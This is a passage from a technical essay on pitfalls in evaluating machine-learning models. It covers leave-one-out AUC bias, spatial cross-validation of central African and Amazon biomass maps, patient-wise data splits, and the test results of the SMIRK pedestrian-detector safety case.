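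The simulations that checked this used ten inputs, six of which had no effect, and samples of 100 to 100,000 cases. The estimated variance of the difference was too small, and the intervals covered the true difference far less often than they should have. The same happened when an inner cross-validation chose the penalty. Ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, passed the test both for a single model and for a comparison. A close relative of the Lasso also passed when every input had a real effect, but it failed with even one irrelevant input.

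A difference between two nearly identical models has no practical importance, but if its interval wrongly excludes zero, a paper can report it as an improvement. Bayle and colleagues offer a safe alternative, which builds a 95% interval for the difference from a 97.5% interval for each model's error. The lower end is the bottom of the first model's interval minus the top of the second's, and the upper end is the top of the first minus the bottom of the second. If the intervals are 20% to 26% and 21% to 27%, the difference lies between −7 and +5 points. This works whenever the separate intervals are valid, but the result can be very wide because the method doesn't account for both models' tendency to do badly on the same cases.

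### Choosing the best of many models by the same score

A valid interval for one model no longer applies if the researcher picked that model because it had the lowest error rate. Suppose 20 models each have a true error rate of 20%, and the researcher tests each on 100 cases. If their mistakes are independent, the lowest of the 20 observed error rates will average about 13%. With 100 models, it will average about 11%. The chosen model's error rate on new cases will still average 20%, because all the models are equally accurate.

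Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but it persists as long as the ranking depends partly on luck. It is larger in small datasets, where scores vary more. The models can also be hard to count, since each penalty setting and each selection of inputs that the researcher tried is another model. Bates and colleagues cite corrections for this bias proposed by Varma and Simon in 2006 and by Tibshirani and Tibshirani in 2009.

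The researcher can avoid the bias by repeating the choice of model inside every training set. For each outer fold, the researcher uses an inner cross-validation on the other folds to pick the best of the 20 models, then tests the winner on the outer fold. In the example, the average over the outer folds would be about 20%, because the cases that produced each score had no part in the choice. This procedure is also called nested cross-validation, but it is meant to remove optimism from the score, whereas Bates and colleagues use nesting to find the right width for an interval. The test cases must still be unrelated to the training cases, which random folds do not guarantee when several records come from one patient or place.

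### A reversal caused by leaving one case out

Selection inflates a score, but pooling predictions across folds can make it far too low. Suppose a dataset has ten cases, five of them positive, and a model ignores the inputs and predicts the proportion of positives in its training set. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, the model trains on the other nine cases, so it predicts 4/9 when the held-out case is positive and 5/9 when it is negative. Every positive case therefore gets a lower prediction than every negative case.

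| Held-out case | Positives left in training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 5 positives | 4 of 9 | 0.444 |
| Each of the 5 negatives | 5 of 9 | 0.556 |

Every positive case gets a lower prediction than every negative one, so the pooled AUC is 0 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. Each of the ten models predicts a single value for all cases, so the perfect negative relation appears only when the researcher pools the folds, much as in a Simpson reversal.

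Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this happens in any dataset. If N cases have an average outcome of μ, leaving out a case with outcome y changes the training average to (Nμ − y)/(N − 1), so a higher held-out outcome always means a lower training average. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two possible averages differ by 1/(N − 1), or about 0.001 with 1,000 cases, but the AUC for this model is still 0 because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions.

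The problem barely affects squared error. For the same model with N cases, R squared is 1 − (N/(N − 1))², which is −0.23 with ten cases and −0.02 with 100. Predicting the overall average would give 0. The effect on accuracy depends on the cut-off. In the ten-case example, calling every prediction above 0.5 positive gives an accuracy of 0%. But if only a tenth of a large dataset were positive, both predictions would be well below 0.5, and the small shift between them would not change how any case is classified.

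Real models use their inputs, but their predictions also tend towards the training average, especially when the inputs contain little information. Austin and colleagues generated random inputs and random outcomes, for which the AUC should average 0.5. Under leave-one-out, regularised logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, whose predictions stay less close to the training average, both averaged 0.48. Larger folds reduce the bias but don't remove it. A model designed to exploit it, by predicting the negative of the training average, had an AUC of 1.00 with one case left out and still averaged 0.55 with 100 of 250 to 300 cases left out.

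The proposed remedy is to remove one more case from each training set, chosen at random from those with the opposite outcome to the held-out case. In the ten-case example, every training set then has four positives and four negatives, so every prediction is 0.5 and the ties give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC of logistic regression on the random data also returned to about 0.5. The drawback is that each model has one fewer training case.

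They then applied the method to 49 public datasets, cut down to 50 cases each. The median AUC for logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with rebalancing. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 before rebalancing, and none had one below 0.4 afterwards. For models from published medical studies, which found real patterns in their data, the changes were much smaller:

| Prediction | Ordinary leave-one-out | Rebalanced |
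|---|---|---|
| Premature birth | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Complications of cancer immunotherapy | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

The random data provide stronger evidence than the higher scores do, because the right answer is known and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation missed it. A higher score alone does not show that the estimate is more accurate. The medical results suggest that the bias rarely changes the conclusion about a model with a clear signal but could hide a weak signal completely.

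The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. The preprint *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) compared 13 strengths of regularisation on the immunotherapy data. Stronger regularisation keeps predictions closer to the training average, so ordinary leave-one-out gave it lower scores and favoured weak settings. With rebalancing, strong settings scored best, with an AUC of 0.845. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of 13 on the same patients. But rebalancing still helped when an inner cross-validation chose the strength, with AUCs of 0.835 and 0.838 compared with 0.815 and 0.819.

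Giving every fold exactly the same proportion of positives also removes the bias, but only some fold sizes allow this. On random data with a fifth of the cases positive, folds of five cases with one positive each gave an average AUC of about 0.5. When a tenth of the cases were positive, no fold of five could match the overall proportion, and the AUCs stayed below 0.45. Adjusting the predictions afterwards is riskier. After each model's predictions were rescaled by its predictions on the training set, a nearest-neighbour method scored above 0.5 on random data, and above 0.8 when one outcome was rare.

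Another option for the AUC is to leave out one positive and one negative case together, train a model on the rest, and compare only its predictions for those two cases. The training average is then the same for both, so a model that simply predicts that average produces a tie. O'Connell and Speiser find that this leave-pair-out design has the same variance advantage for the AUC as leave-one-out has for errors on single cases. It requires one model per pair, so 50 positive and 50 negative cases require 2,500 models, compared with 100 for rebalanced leave-one-out.

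## Cross-validation of forest maps and patient records

Neighbouring patches of rainforest are usually more alike than patches picked at random, and recordings from the same patient are usually more alike than recordings from different patients. If random folds split such a pair between the training and test sets, the test is easier than predicting for a new place or a new patient. The cross-validation score can then be far too optimistic for both the final model and the average model, whereas with independent cases the main doubt was which of the two it describes.

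### A map of forest biomass in central Africa

Estimates of the carbon stored in tropical forests rely on maps of above-ground biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. Two widely used maps of the tropics had good validation scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that the scores were misleading. They couldn't retest the maps because the mapmakers had not released the underlying data, so they built a similar model from their own data.

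Their data came from logging companies' inventories in five countries, which covered 11.8 million trees in 191,563 plots. They averaged the plots over one-kilometre squares and removed squares with thin forest cover, too few plots or recent clearing or fire, which left 28,225 squares. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training cases into groups with similar inputs and predicts the average outcome of the group that a new case falls into. Nine of the model's 36 inputs came from satellite images, and the other 27 described climate, terrain and soil.

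Biomass in one square was correlated with biomass in others up to about 120 km away. Correlations in the inputs extended for roughly 250 to 500 km.

Ploton and colleagues first tested the model with ten random folds. They then grouped the squares into 44 geographical clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time.

| Test | R squared | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
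|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 (19%) |
| 44 geographical folds | 0.14 | 77.5 (26%) |
| Always predicting the training average | – | 82 (28%) |

R squared here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass. The model would score about 0.11 with geographical folds if R squared were instead calculated from squared error, with 82 tonnes as the benchmark.

Squares at the edge of a cluster still had training squares just across the boundary, so the researchers ran a stricter test. For each of 1,000 test squares, they removed every training square within a given radius, which they raised from zero to 150 km. R squared fell from 0.50 at a radius of zero to about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km.

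### How a model scores well by recognising a location

The random folds let the model do well without learning how climate or satellite readings relate to biomass:

1. The inputs change gradually across the region, so a square's combination of values indicates roughly where it is. When Ploton and colleagues trained a model to predict coordinates from the inputs, its typical error was about 25 km.
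2. The inventories cover dense clusters of squares. A square held out at random therefore has many training squares close by.
3. The random forest groups the held-out square with training squares that have similar inputs, and most of these are its neighbours.
4. It predicts their average biomass. This is usually close to the right answer, because biomass is similar over distances much longer than 25 km.

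An invented example shows why this fails elsewhere. Three distant forests have annual rainfall of 1,700, 1,750 and 1,800 mm and biomass of 250, 400 and 300 tonnes per hectare. With random folds, the training data include squares from all three forests, so a model learns to predict 400 tonnes at 1,750 mm, even though rainfall only identifies the forest and doesn't explain its biomass. If we hold out the whole middle forest, the closest matches have 250 and 300 tonnes, so the prediction is at least 100 tonnes too low.

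To check this explanation, the researchers trained a second random forest on only the squares' coordinates. It did about as well as the full model at every radius. This is strong evidence that the 36 inputs added little beyond location, but it doesn't prove that the full model used them only to identify location. Some of the relations it learned may have been real but limited to one district, and those would also have failed at a distance.

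Analysts often check a model's errors for a spatial pattern, but this check would have missed the problem. The errors from the random folds showed no such pattern because the model had already incorporated it into its predictions.

Maps of other things may have the same weakness. A worldwide map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) had an R squared of 0.86 with 73 inputs and random folds. Using the published data, Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 from coordinates alone. They claim that the earlier biomass maps would be no better than interpolating between the measured points, not that the maps are wrong. They also note that other ways of using the satellite data, such as including seasonal changes, might work better.

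### The case for a random sample of the mapped area

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied that spatial cross-validation was worse than the problem it was meant to fix. They define a map's accuracy over every square on the map, for example as the square root of the mean squared error. The sound way to estimate it is to measure biomass at a probability sample of new places, in which every square has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If all squares have the same chance, the same calculation on the sample gives the estimate.

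Some of these new places may be right next to training squares. This isn't a problem, because the sample includes near and distant places in about the same proportions as the map. The random selection also makes the sampled errors independent in the statistical sense needed here, even if neighbouring forests are similar.

To compare the methods, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon as the truth, so that they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They trained random forests on 500 squares at a time, laid out in a regular grid, at random or in clusters, and repeated each layout 500 times.

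A probability sample gave unbiased error estimates for all three layouts. Cross-validation with random folds was nearly unbiased for the grid and random layouts but underestimated the error for the clustered one. Both kinds of spatial cross-validation overestimated the error for all three layouts, and the kind that left a gap around each test square overestimated it severely.

The overestimate arose because the researchers tested predictions at a distance the finished map would never require. In an area of that size, 500 squares on a regular grid are about 55 km apart, so hardly any place is more than 40 km from a training square. But the researchers followed Ploton and colleagues' procedure and set the gap slightly above the distance over which biomass was correlated, so they removed all training squares within 350 km.

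Wadoux and colleagues conclude that nobody should use spatial cross-validation to assess a map. But their simulation doesn't support the 0.53 in central Africa, because the inventories there are clustered, and random folds were too optimistic for clustered samples in the simulation.

### Interpolation and prediction in a new region

The disagreement is about how far the test cases should be from the training cases. Interpolation is predicting for places between nearby measured ones, and extrapolation is predicting for places far from or unlike the measured ones. Each test measures a different mixture of the two.

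| Method | Distance from test places to training places | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | As short as between the training places themselves | Error close to existing measurements |
| Geographical folds or a gap | Longer, and set by the analyst | Error at about that distance, as in a new region |
| Probability sample | The same mixture as on the map | Average error of this map |

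A map's mean squared error is a weighted average of its mean squared errors at each distance from the measured squares, just as an overall error rate is a weighted average over operating conditions. Suppose 30% of a map lies close to measured squares, where the root mean squared error is 57 tonnes, and 70% lies more than 100 km away, where it is 82 tonnes. The error for the whole map is √(0.3 × 57² + 0.7 × 82²), or about 75 tonnes. Cross-validation would give 57 tonnes with random folds and 82 tonnes with a 100 km gap, so only the probability sample would give the correct error for the whole map.

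Spatial cross-validation is therefore the wrong way to assess a well-sampled map, but it is reasonable for someone who wants to apply the model in a country with no forest inventories. Ploton and colleagues had both purposes in mind, since they criticised the published maps and asked whether such models transfer to unknown locations. Wadoux and colleagues fairly object that such studies rarely define what it means to validate a "mapping model" rather than a map.

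A probability sample is also often unavailable. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* used whatever field data could be found, because national inventories use different methods and mostly restrict access. In a remote rainforest, the selected places may be impossible to reach.

### Folds that match the distances on the map

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, argue that most maps fall between pure interpolation and pure extrapolation. To find a map's position between the two, they compare the distances from each training place to its nearest neighbour in the training data with the distances from each place on the map to its nearest training place. They measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of distances would have to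 shift to match the other. It is small when the training places are spread at random over the map, and grows as they become more clustered.

Their preferred method, k-nearest neighbour distance matching, chooses folds so that held-out places are about as far from the training data as the places the map must predict. The folds are close to random when the data are evenly spread, and more widely separated when the data are clustered. The aim is to make the test as hard as the real task, whether or not the test and training cases are independent.

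Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation 100 times, adding a layout with moderate gaps and one in which the model had to predict for a new region. Distance matching gave reliable estimates in every layout except the new region, where all forms of cross-validation overestimated the model's accuracy. Linnenbrink helped develop the method, and the test used one type of model in one part of the Amazon. An independent comparison elsewhere would therefore be valuable.

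Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that, like several earlier ones, found that random folds gave overly optimistic estimates for clustered data, and that spatial folds gave overly pessimistic ones unless the clustering was strong. They also describe a proposal by Brenning and Suesse (2026) to keep the folds as they are and weight the errors to represent the prediction task. This works only if the folds include some test cases at the distances that matter, because otherwise there are no errors at those distances to weight.

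For the new region, Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting both the map and its accuracy figure to an "area of applicability", where the inputs differ from the training data no more than the held-out inputs did during cross-validation. Within that area, the estimates came closer to the true error. Random folds give a much smaller area than the other methods, so a high score from random folds may be correct for only a small part of the map.

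*Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* describes a biomass map tested by holding out geographical clusters, usually one of ten at a time. In *Loss of tropical moist broadleaf forest*, a map of African biomass has an R squared of 0.85 against measurements from aircraft, but its makers warn that this may be too optimistic because the test sites were close to the training data. The map's R squared against field plots was 0.70.

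### Splitting medical data by record or by patient

Medical datasets often contain hundreds of records from each patient. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of dividing these records for cross-validation. A record-wise split assigns each record to a fold at random, so one patient's records usually end up in both the training and test sets. A subject-wise split keeps all of a patient's records in the same fold.

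They give a hypothetical example in which a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records, all at the same speed. With a record-wise split, the training data nearly always include the test person's exact speed with the right diagnosis, so the model is 100% accurate. With a subject-wise split, it misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy is about 50%. The model trained on the record-wise split has learned to recognise the four people, much as the X-ray networks could recognise a hospital.

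The real data came from 30 volunteers who carried a smartphone while walking, climbing and descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. A random forest had to identify the activity in each of 10,299 records from 2.56 seconds of movement.

| | 2 people, 2 folds | 30 people, 2 folds | 30 people, 30 folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with record-wise split | 2% | About 2% | About 2% |
| Error with subject-wise split | 27% | 9% | 7% |

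The record-wise score therefore understates the error for a new user by a factor of three or more. Every volunteer did all six activities, so recognising the person would not reveal the activity, though the model could still benefit from having seen how that person walks or sits. In diagnosis, recognising the patient could be enough, because a disease usually stays the same across all of a patient's records.

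Saeb and colleagues simulated the diagnostic case. Each measurement was the sum of a disease effect, a fixed effect of the person, variation between records and a little noise. They trained random forests on between 4 and 32 people and tested them on ten new people to find the true error. Subject-wise estimates were close to this error, but record-wise estimates were much too low. With few people, increasing the differences between them greatly increased the subject-wise error but hardly changed the record-wise error. The gap between the two estimates narrowed with more people, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

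They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes, and found that 28 used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13.0% with subject-wise ones. The papers dealt with different tasks, so the split may not explain the whole gap. The two groups had nearly the same number of citations, which suggests that readers didn't penalise the weaker method.

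Some newer studies still use record-wise splits. The review *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* identifies two studies that divided pooled daily records at random, one that held out whole participants and one that didn't report which method it used.

### The objections to splitting by patient

The journal published the paper with a response, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), in which both reviewers gave their views and Saeb's team replied.

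Max Little, one of the reviewers, argues that the problem is confounded predictions, which changing the split can't fix. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age, and a subject-wise split will still give it a good score. He worries that readers would then trust the result because it followed the approved procedure.

Little's more technical objection is that records can cluster by person and still be independent draws from one overall mixture of people, as cross-validation assumes. In voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, he found almost no correlation between successive records of the same person. Splitting such data randomly gives the training and test sets the same distribution, while holding out a person gives them different distributions. The model may then do badly because its training data lacks part of the pattern,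 and he argues that this underfitting could explain the higher subject-wise errors.

The argument is valid if future records will come from people already in the dataset. But a new patient is not in the mixture, so part of the pattern will be missing in practice too. Subject-wise error fell from 27% to 9% as the number of volunteers grew, which shows how much a model can lack when it is trained on few people, but a clinic using that model would have the same problem.

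Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argues that the intended use should determine the split. A model for diagnosing new patients should be tested on patients who are not in its training data. A model that follows known patients over time should be trained on their earlier records and tested on their later ones. Saeb's team points out that a record-wise split is wrong even for this second use, because it lets the model use a patient's later records to predict earlier ones. Varoquaux also advises against leaving out one case at a time and prefers test sets of about 10% to 20% of the data, which give a better measure of the error.

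Little's and Saeb's teams agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Saeb's team accepts that a subject-wise score can still be too optimistic if researchers keep adjusting a model after seeing its test results. Little's team suggests running both kinds of split and treating an unexpected difference between the scores as a sign that the model may be recognising individuals. That check is easy to run and would have revealed the problem in the smartphone data.

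### Holding out whole schools

Keevers gives an example that covers both disputes, in which someone wants to predict pupils' marks from data on several schools. Marks depend partly on the pupil, such as hours of study, and partly on the school, such as the quality of teaching. Holding out single pupils estimates the error for new pupils at schools already in the data, while holding out whole schools estimates the error at new schools. A random split can mix the two in proportions that depend on how the data was collected.

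The test should therefore hold out whole units of the kind that will be new when the system is used. If the system will be used on new patients at the same hospital, the unit is the patient, and if it will be used at other hospitals, the unit is the hospital. For a map, the unit is a region as far from the training data as the places where people will use the predictions. When several kinds of unit will be new at once, such as hospitals and years, the test should hold out all of them.

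Larger units give fewer independent tests. A dataset of 1,000 pupils at five schools provides only five tests of how well the model does at a new school, so the average error may be very uncertain even though it comes from 1,000 predictions. Little makes a similar point about studies with few patients. Reducing this uncertainty requires data from more schools, since adding pupils at the same five would barely help.

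Tests on entirely separate datasets are still rare in medicine. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* found them in only 4% of the studies it reviewed. In *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, the figure was one study in 42.

### What no split can supply

Every split rearranges the same cases, so it can't show how a model handles conditions that nobody sampled. Keevers gives the example of a model that predicts income from data on men only. However the analyst divides the men, the score doesn't reliably measure how well the model predicts women's income unless the two groups are similar, and the data can't establish that they are. The simulated new region in the Amazon had the same problem, so even widely separated folds overestimated the model's performance.

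A split also can't include changes that happen after the data were collected. Google Flu Trends estimated influenza activity from people's searches and closely matched official American figures in 2007. Between 2009 and 2012, it misjudged both the timing and the intensity of outbreaks. Keevers notes that the exact cause is unclear, but Google kept changing its search engine and people's habits changed too. For such data, training on earlier years and testing on later ones is better than a random split because it shows how much past changes would have hurt performance, though it can't show the effect of future changes.

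Using a model can cause such a change. A trading strategy may look profitable on past share prices, but buying the shares moves the price, and no historical test includes that effect. The pneumonia model had a similar flaw, since acting on its predictions would have changed the care that made them accurate.

Cross-validation is also limited by the quality of the labels, because the score measures agreement with them. Keevers mentions that doctors once treated schizophrenia and bipolar disorder as separate conditions and now consider them part of a spectrum. A classifier trained to separate the two could keep its high score on the old records while becoming less useful to doctors. Similarly, the score doesn't reveal a sensor's miscalibration if it distorts the training and test data equally.

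These examples support Keevers's conclusion that cross-validation is insufficient on its own, but he goes too far in claiming that it can't detect related cases. Cross-validation with a different split revealed both the fall in R squared from 0.53 to 0.14 in central Africa and the rise in error from 2% to 7% in the smartphone data. But to choose the right split, researchers have to suspect which unit links the cases, such as the patient, and have a record of it. If a hospital removes patient identifiers before sharing its data, researchers may be unable to tell which records belong to the same patient.

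He recommends treating cross-validation as a first assessment and monitoring the system once it is in use. For a diagnostic model, that means comparing its predictions with diagnoses that doctors later confirm, including for patients it classified as healthy. Otherwise the hospital will learn about false alarms but not about missed cases.

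## A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A test score supports one claim in that argument, that the trained model does well enough on cases it has not seen. The safety case must also include arguments that the test data match the conditions of use, that the required score is high enough, and that the rest of the system can handle the model's errors. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods for producing evidence for a safety case at each stage, from collecting data to running the finished system.

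AMLAS, guidance that the University of York published in 2021, sets out the steps for building a safety case. Engineers first turn the hazards of the whole system into requirements for the model and its data. They then train the model, test it on data that had no influence on training, and test it again inside the complete system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows this guidance and gives the whole safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Its tables show results for separate classes of pedestrian next to the overall result, and the detector did much worse on some classes than on average.

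### The operating domain and the requirements

SMIRK's radar detects objects in front of the car. If the car would hit one within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then checks whether the object looks like anything in the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes all the checks, the car brakes at full power.

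Borg and colleagues kept the operating domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at a constant speed. This keeps the safety case manageable, but the results don't apply to night, rain or city streets.

Four of the requirements limit the model's errors:

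- It must find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m.
- It must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
- It must raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 m.
- In at least 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 m more than once.

The model must also perform as required in every situation within the operating domain. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in AMLAS and checked that SMIRK could achieve it. They adapted the other limits from earlier studies, so none of the four limits comes from a calculation of how many collisions would be acceptable.

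### Results for each class of pedestrian

The simulator had eight human figures. Each figure moved through the same 616 scenes, crossing the road or walking along it at various speeds, angles and distances. Borg and colleagues used three figures for development and two for internal tests. They reserved the other three (a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker) for a final test, run by engineers who had not built the model. Holding out whole figures is a stricter test than holding out single images, for the same reason that medical researchers hold out whole patients.

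| Pedestrians in the final test | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Within 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m away | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly out of the picture | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Man | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
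| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

SMIRK seems to detect the child least reliably of the three pedestrian figures, so Borg and colleagues split the child's results by distance. With both networks running, SMIRK missed the child in 24% of images beyond 80 m, where the child fills only a few pixels, but in 0.6% of images within 80 m. The requirements apply only up to 80 m, and SMIRK comfortably met them for the child in that range.

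Pedestrians partly out of the picture are a real case of masking. The detector missed 165 of them, the same number it missed among all pedestrians within 50 m. These are almost certainly the same 165 images, because a pedestrian near the road touches the edge of the picture only at close range. This class therefore accounts for every miss within 50 m, though it makes up only 1.2% of the pedestrians there. Its miss rate is 16%, the highest possible for a class of that size when the average is 0.19%.

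Sixteen percent is more than twice the 7% limit, but Borg and colleagues applied the limit only to the average within 50 m. They described the result as expected, since partly hidden people are known to be hard to detect, and recorded it in the log of erroneous behaviour that AMLAS requires. They concluded from the final test that SMIRK met all its requirements. This is arguably acceptable, because a person walking into view is usually fully visible a few images later, and SMIRK processes at least ten images a second. But the safety case should include that argument explicitly, since SMIRK is supposed to perform as required in every situation within its domain.

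### A safety check that rejected a construction worker

The detector alone raised 330 false alarms in 158,066 images within 80 m, about twice the permitted rate. To remove these, the second network compresses the part of the image around each detected object and then tries to rebuild it. Borg and colleagues trained this network on the development images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar objects badly, and SMIRK ignores any object with a large enough rebuilding error. This cut the false alarms to 23, well within the limit.

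The second network also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian. All of these pedestrians were within 50 m, and 2,546 of the images showed the construction worker. These rejections raised the average miss rate within 50 m from 0.2% to 3.4%, still under the 7% limit. All three people in the test moved through the same scenes, so each should appear in about 29,000 of the 86,856 images within 50 m. By this estimate, SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of his images, which is over the limit even though the average is not.

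Among the weak classes, Borg and colleagues single out the child and the partly hidden pedestrians. The weak result for the construction worker seems at least as serious, because SMIRK never rechecks an object it has rejected, so a single rejection could prevent the car from braking for him at all.

Tests of the complete system are only slightly reassuring on this point. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios with pedestrians, and in four more with small random changes, and SMIRK braked all eight times. But if it failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters, it would still have a 47% chance of passing all eight tests.

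The second network also raised the share of five-image sequences in which SMIRK missed the pedestrian at least twice, from 0.13% to 2.3%. Borg and colleagues compared this share with a limit of 3% and reported a pass, although the requirement as written allows only 1%.

The hazard analysis gives a reason to accept some extra misses in return for fewer false alarms. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK has missed, but can do nothing about sudden emergency braking on an empty road. That judgement concerns the system as a whole and doesn't explain why one group of pedestrians should bear nearly all the extra risk.

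### How many cases a claim about one class needs

A simulator can produce any number of images of a class, but testers on real roads have to find the cases, and they use sampling statistics to work out how many they need.

Suppose a component fails in a fraction p of the cases in a class. The probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

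(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded from 2.996. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the testers need 299 cases without a failure. They need 473 cases if one fails and 628 if two fail.

If the class makes up 2% of the data and the testers collect at random, they need about 15,000 cases on average to get 300 from that class. To be 95% sure of getting 300, they should plan to collect about 16,500.

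Even this is a bare minimum. A component with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass all 299 tests only 22% of the time, so a developer who plans for exactly 299 cases will usually have to collect more. The 95% confidence also applies to only one class at a time. For 95% confidence in claims about ten classes together, the Bonferroni correction allows each claim only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, which raises the minimum to about 530 cases per class.

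Targeted sampling requires far fewer test cases. Testers who want 300 cases of a class can look for them, for example by filming outside schools, instead of collecting 15,000 random cases to get them. Ashmore and colleagues note that verification data may include cases chosen deliberately to demonstrate a particular point. With ten classes, 300 cases of each come to 3,000, a fifth of the random sample. But a targeted test set no longer has the mix of conditions found on the road, so its average score is a poor estimate of the detector's average performance there. To get a better estimate, the testers have to find each class's share separately, from traffic records for example, and weight the class results by those shares.

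The formula also assumes that tests are independent, but successive video images are not. SMIRK's final test has over 67,000 images of each figure, but they come from 616 scenes. If we count scenes and treat them as random draws, a perfect result would show a failure rate below about 0.5%. The sample is even smaller for the effect of a person's appearance, because "man", "woman" and "child" are each one figure in one set of clothes. The test therefore can't support a claim about men, women or children in general.

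### Conditions in combination

Each extra condition multiplies the number of classes. For the system tests, Borg and colleagues used three starting positions, three distances, six appearances, three speeds and five directions for the pedestrian, and three speeds for the car. That makes 2,430 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 729,000 tests.

Borg and colleagues instead used pairwise testing, which means choosing scenarios so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. It is based on the idea that one or two conditions are enough to trigger most failures. Their 25 scenarios can't cover every pair, although they state that they do. Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them, so full coverage takes at least 30 scenarios.

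In the only scenario where a pedestrian moves straight towards the car, a businesswoman starts running from 20 metres away while the car is travelling at 16 metres per second. The car brakes but hits her at almost its original speed. In the other collision, braking slows the car from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. Both scenarios count as passes because the test was whether SMIRK braked.

Pairwise testing also misses failures that need three conditions at once, such as a child running at dusk. Covering every set of three values in SMIRK's list would take at least 90 scenarios. Testing every combination is impractical for a realistic car, since even ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations. The practical choices are to rule conditions out of the operating domain, as Borg and colleagues did, or to test only the combinations where a failure would do the most harm.

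### Weighting errors by harm

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on research needs in the United States, calls for public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and grade the harm that could result in each. It defines risk as harm multiplied by probability. Developers would train a model to keep the risk below a set tolerance across a range of scenario mixes, since nobody knows exactly which mix the system will meet.

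Weighting misses by harm can change how detectors rank. In an invented example with two detectors, a miss at an ordinary crossing counts as one unit of harm, and a miss when a child steps out close to the car counts as 50.

| | Share of crossings | Harm per miss | Detector A misses | Detector B misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crossing | 98% | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Child close to the car | 2% | 50 | 10% | 1% |
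| Overall error | | | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Expected harm per 1,000 crossings | | | 110 | 30 |

Detector A has the lower overall error but does nearly four times as much harm. If children make up 1% to 5% of crossings, the expected harm ranges from 60 to 260 for A and from 25 to 44 for B. With a tolerance of 50, only B is acceptable, and this holds across the whole range.

The weight of 50 is a judgment, and people will disagree about it, but the disagreement often doesn't change the ranking. Here B does less harm whenever a miss involving a child counts for more than about 5.4 ordinary misses, so people who would choose 20 and people who would choose 200 can agree on B. When the ranking does depend on the weight, the safety case should state that and defend the number.

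The National Academies also warn that a model built to be safe for every mix of conditions may be so cautious that it performs poorly. They suggest research on combining robustness with methods that adapt to the current conditions. They found few public datasets for safety-critical uses of any kind.

### A single error limit derived from system safety

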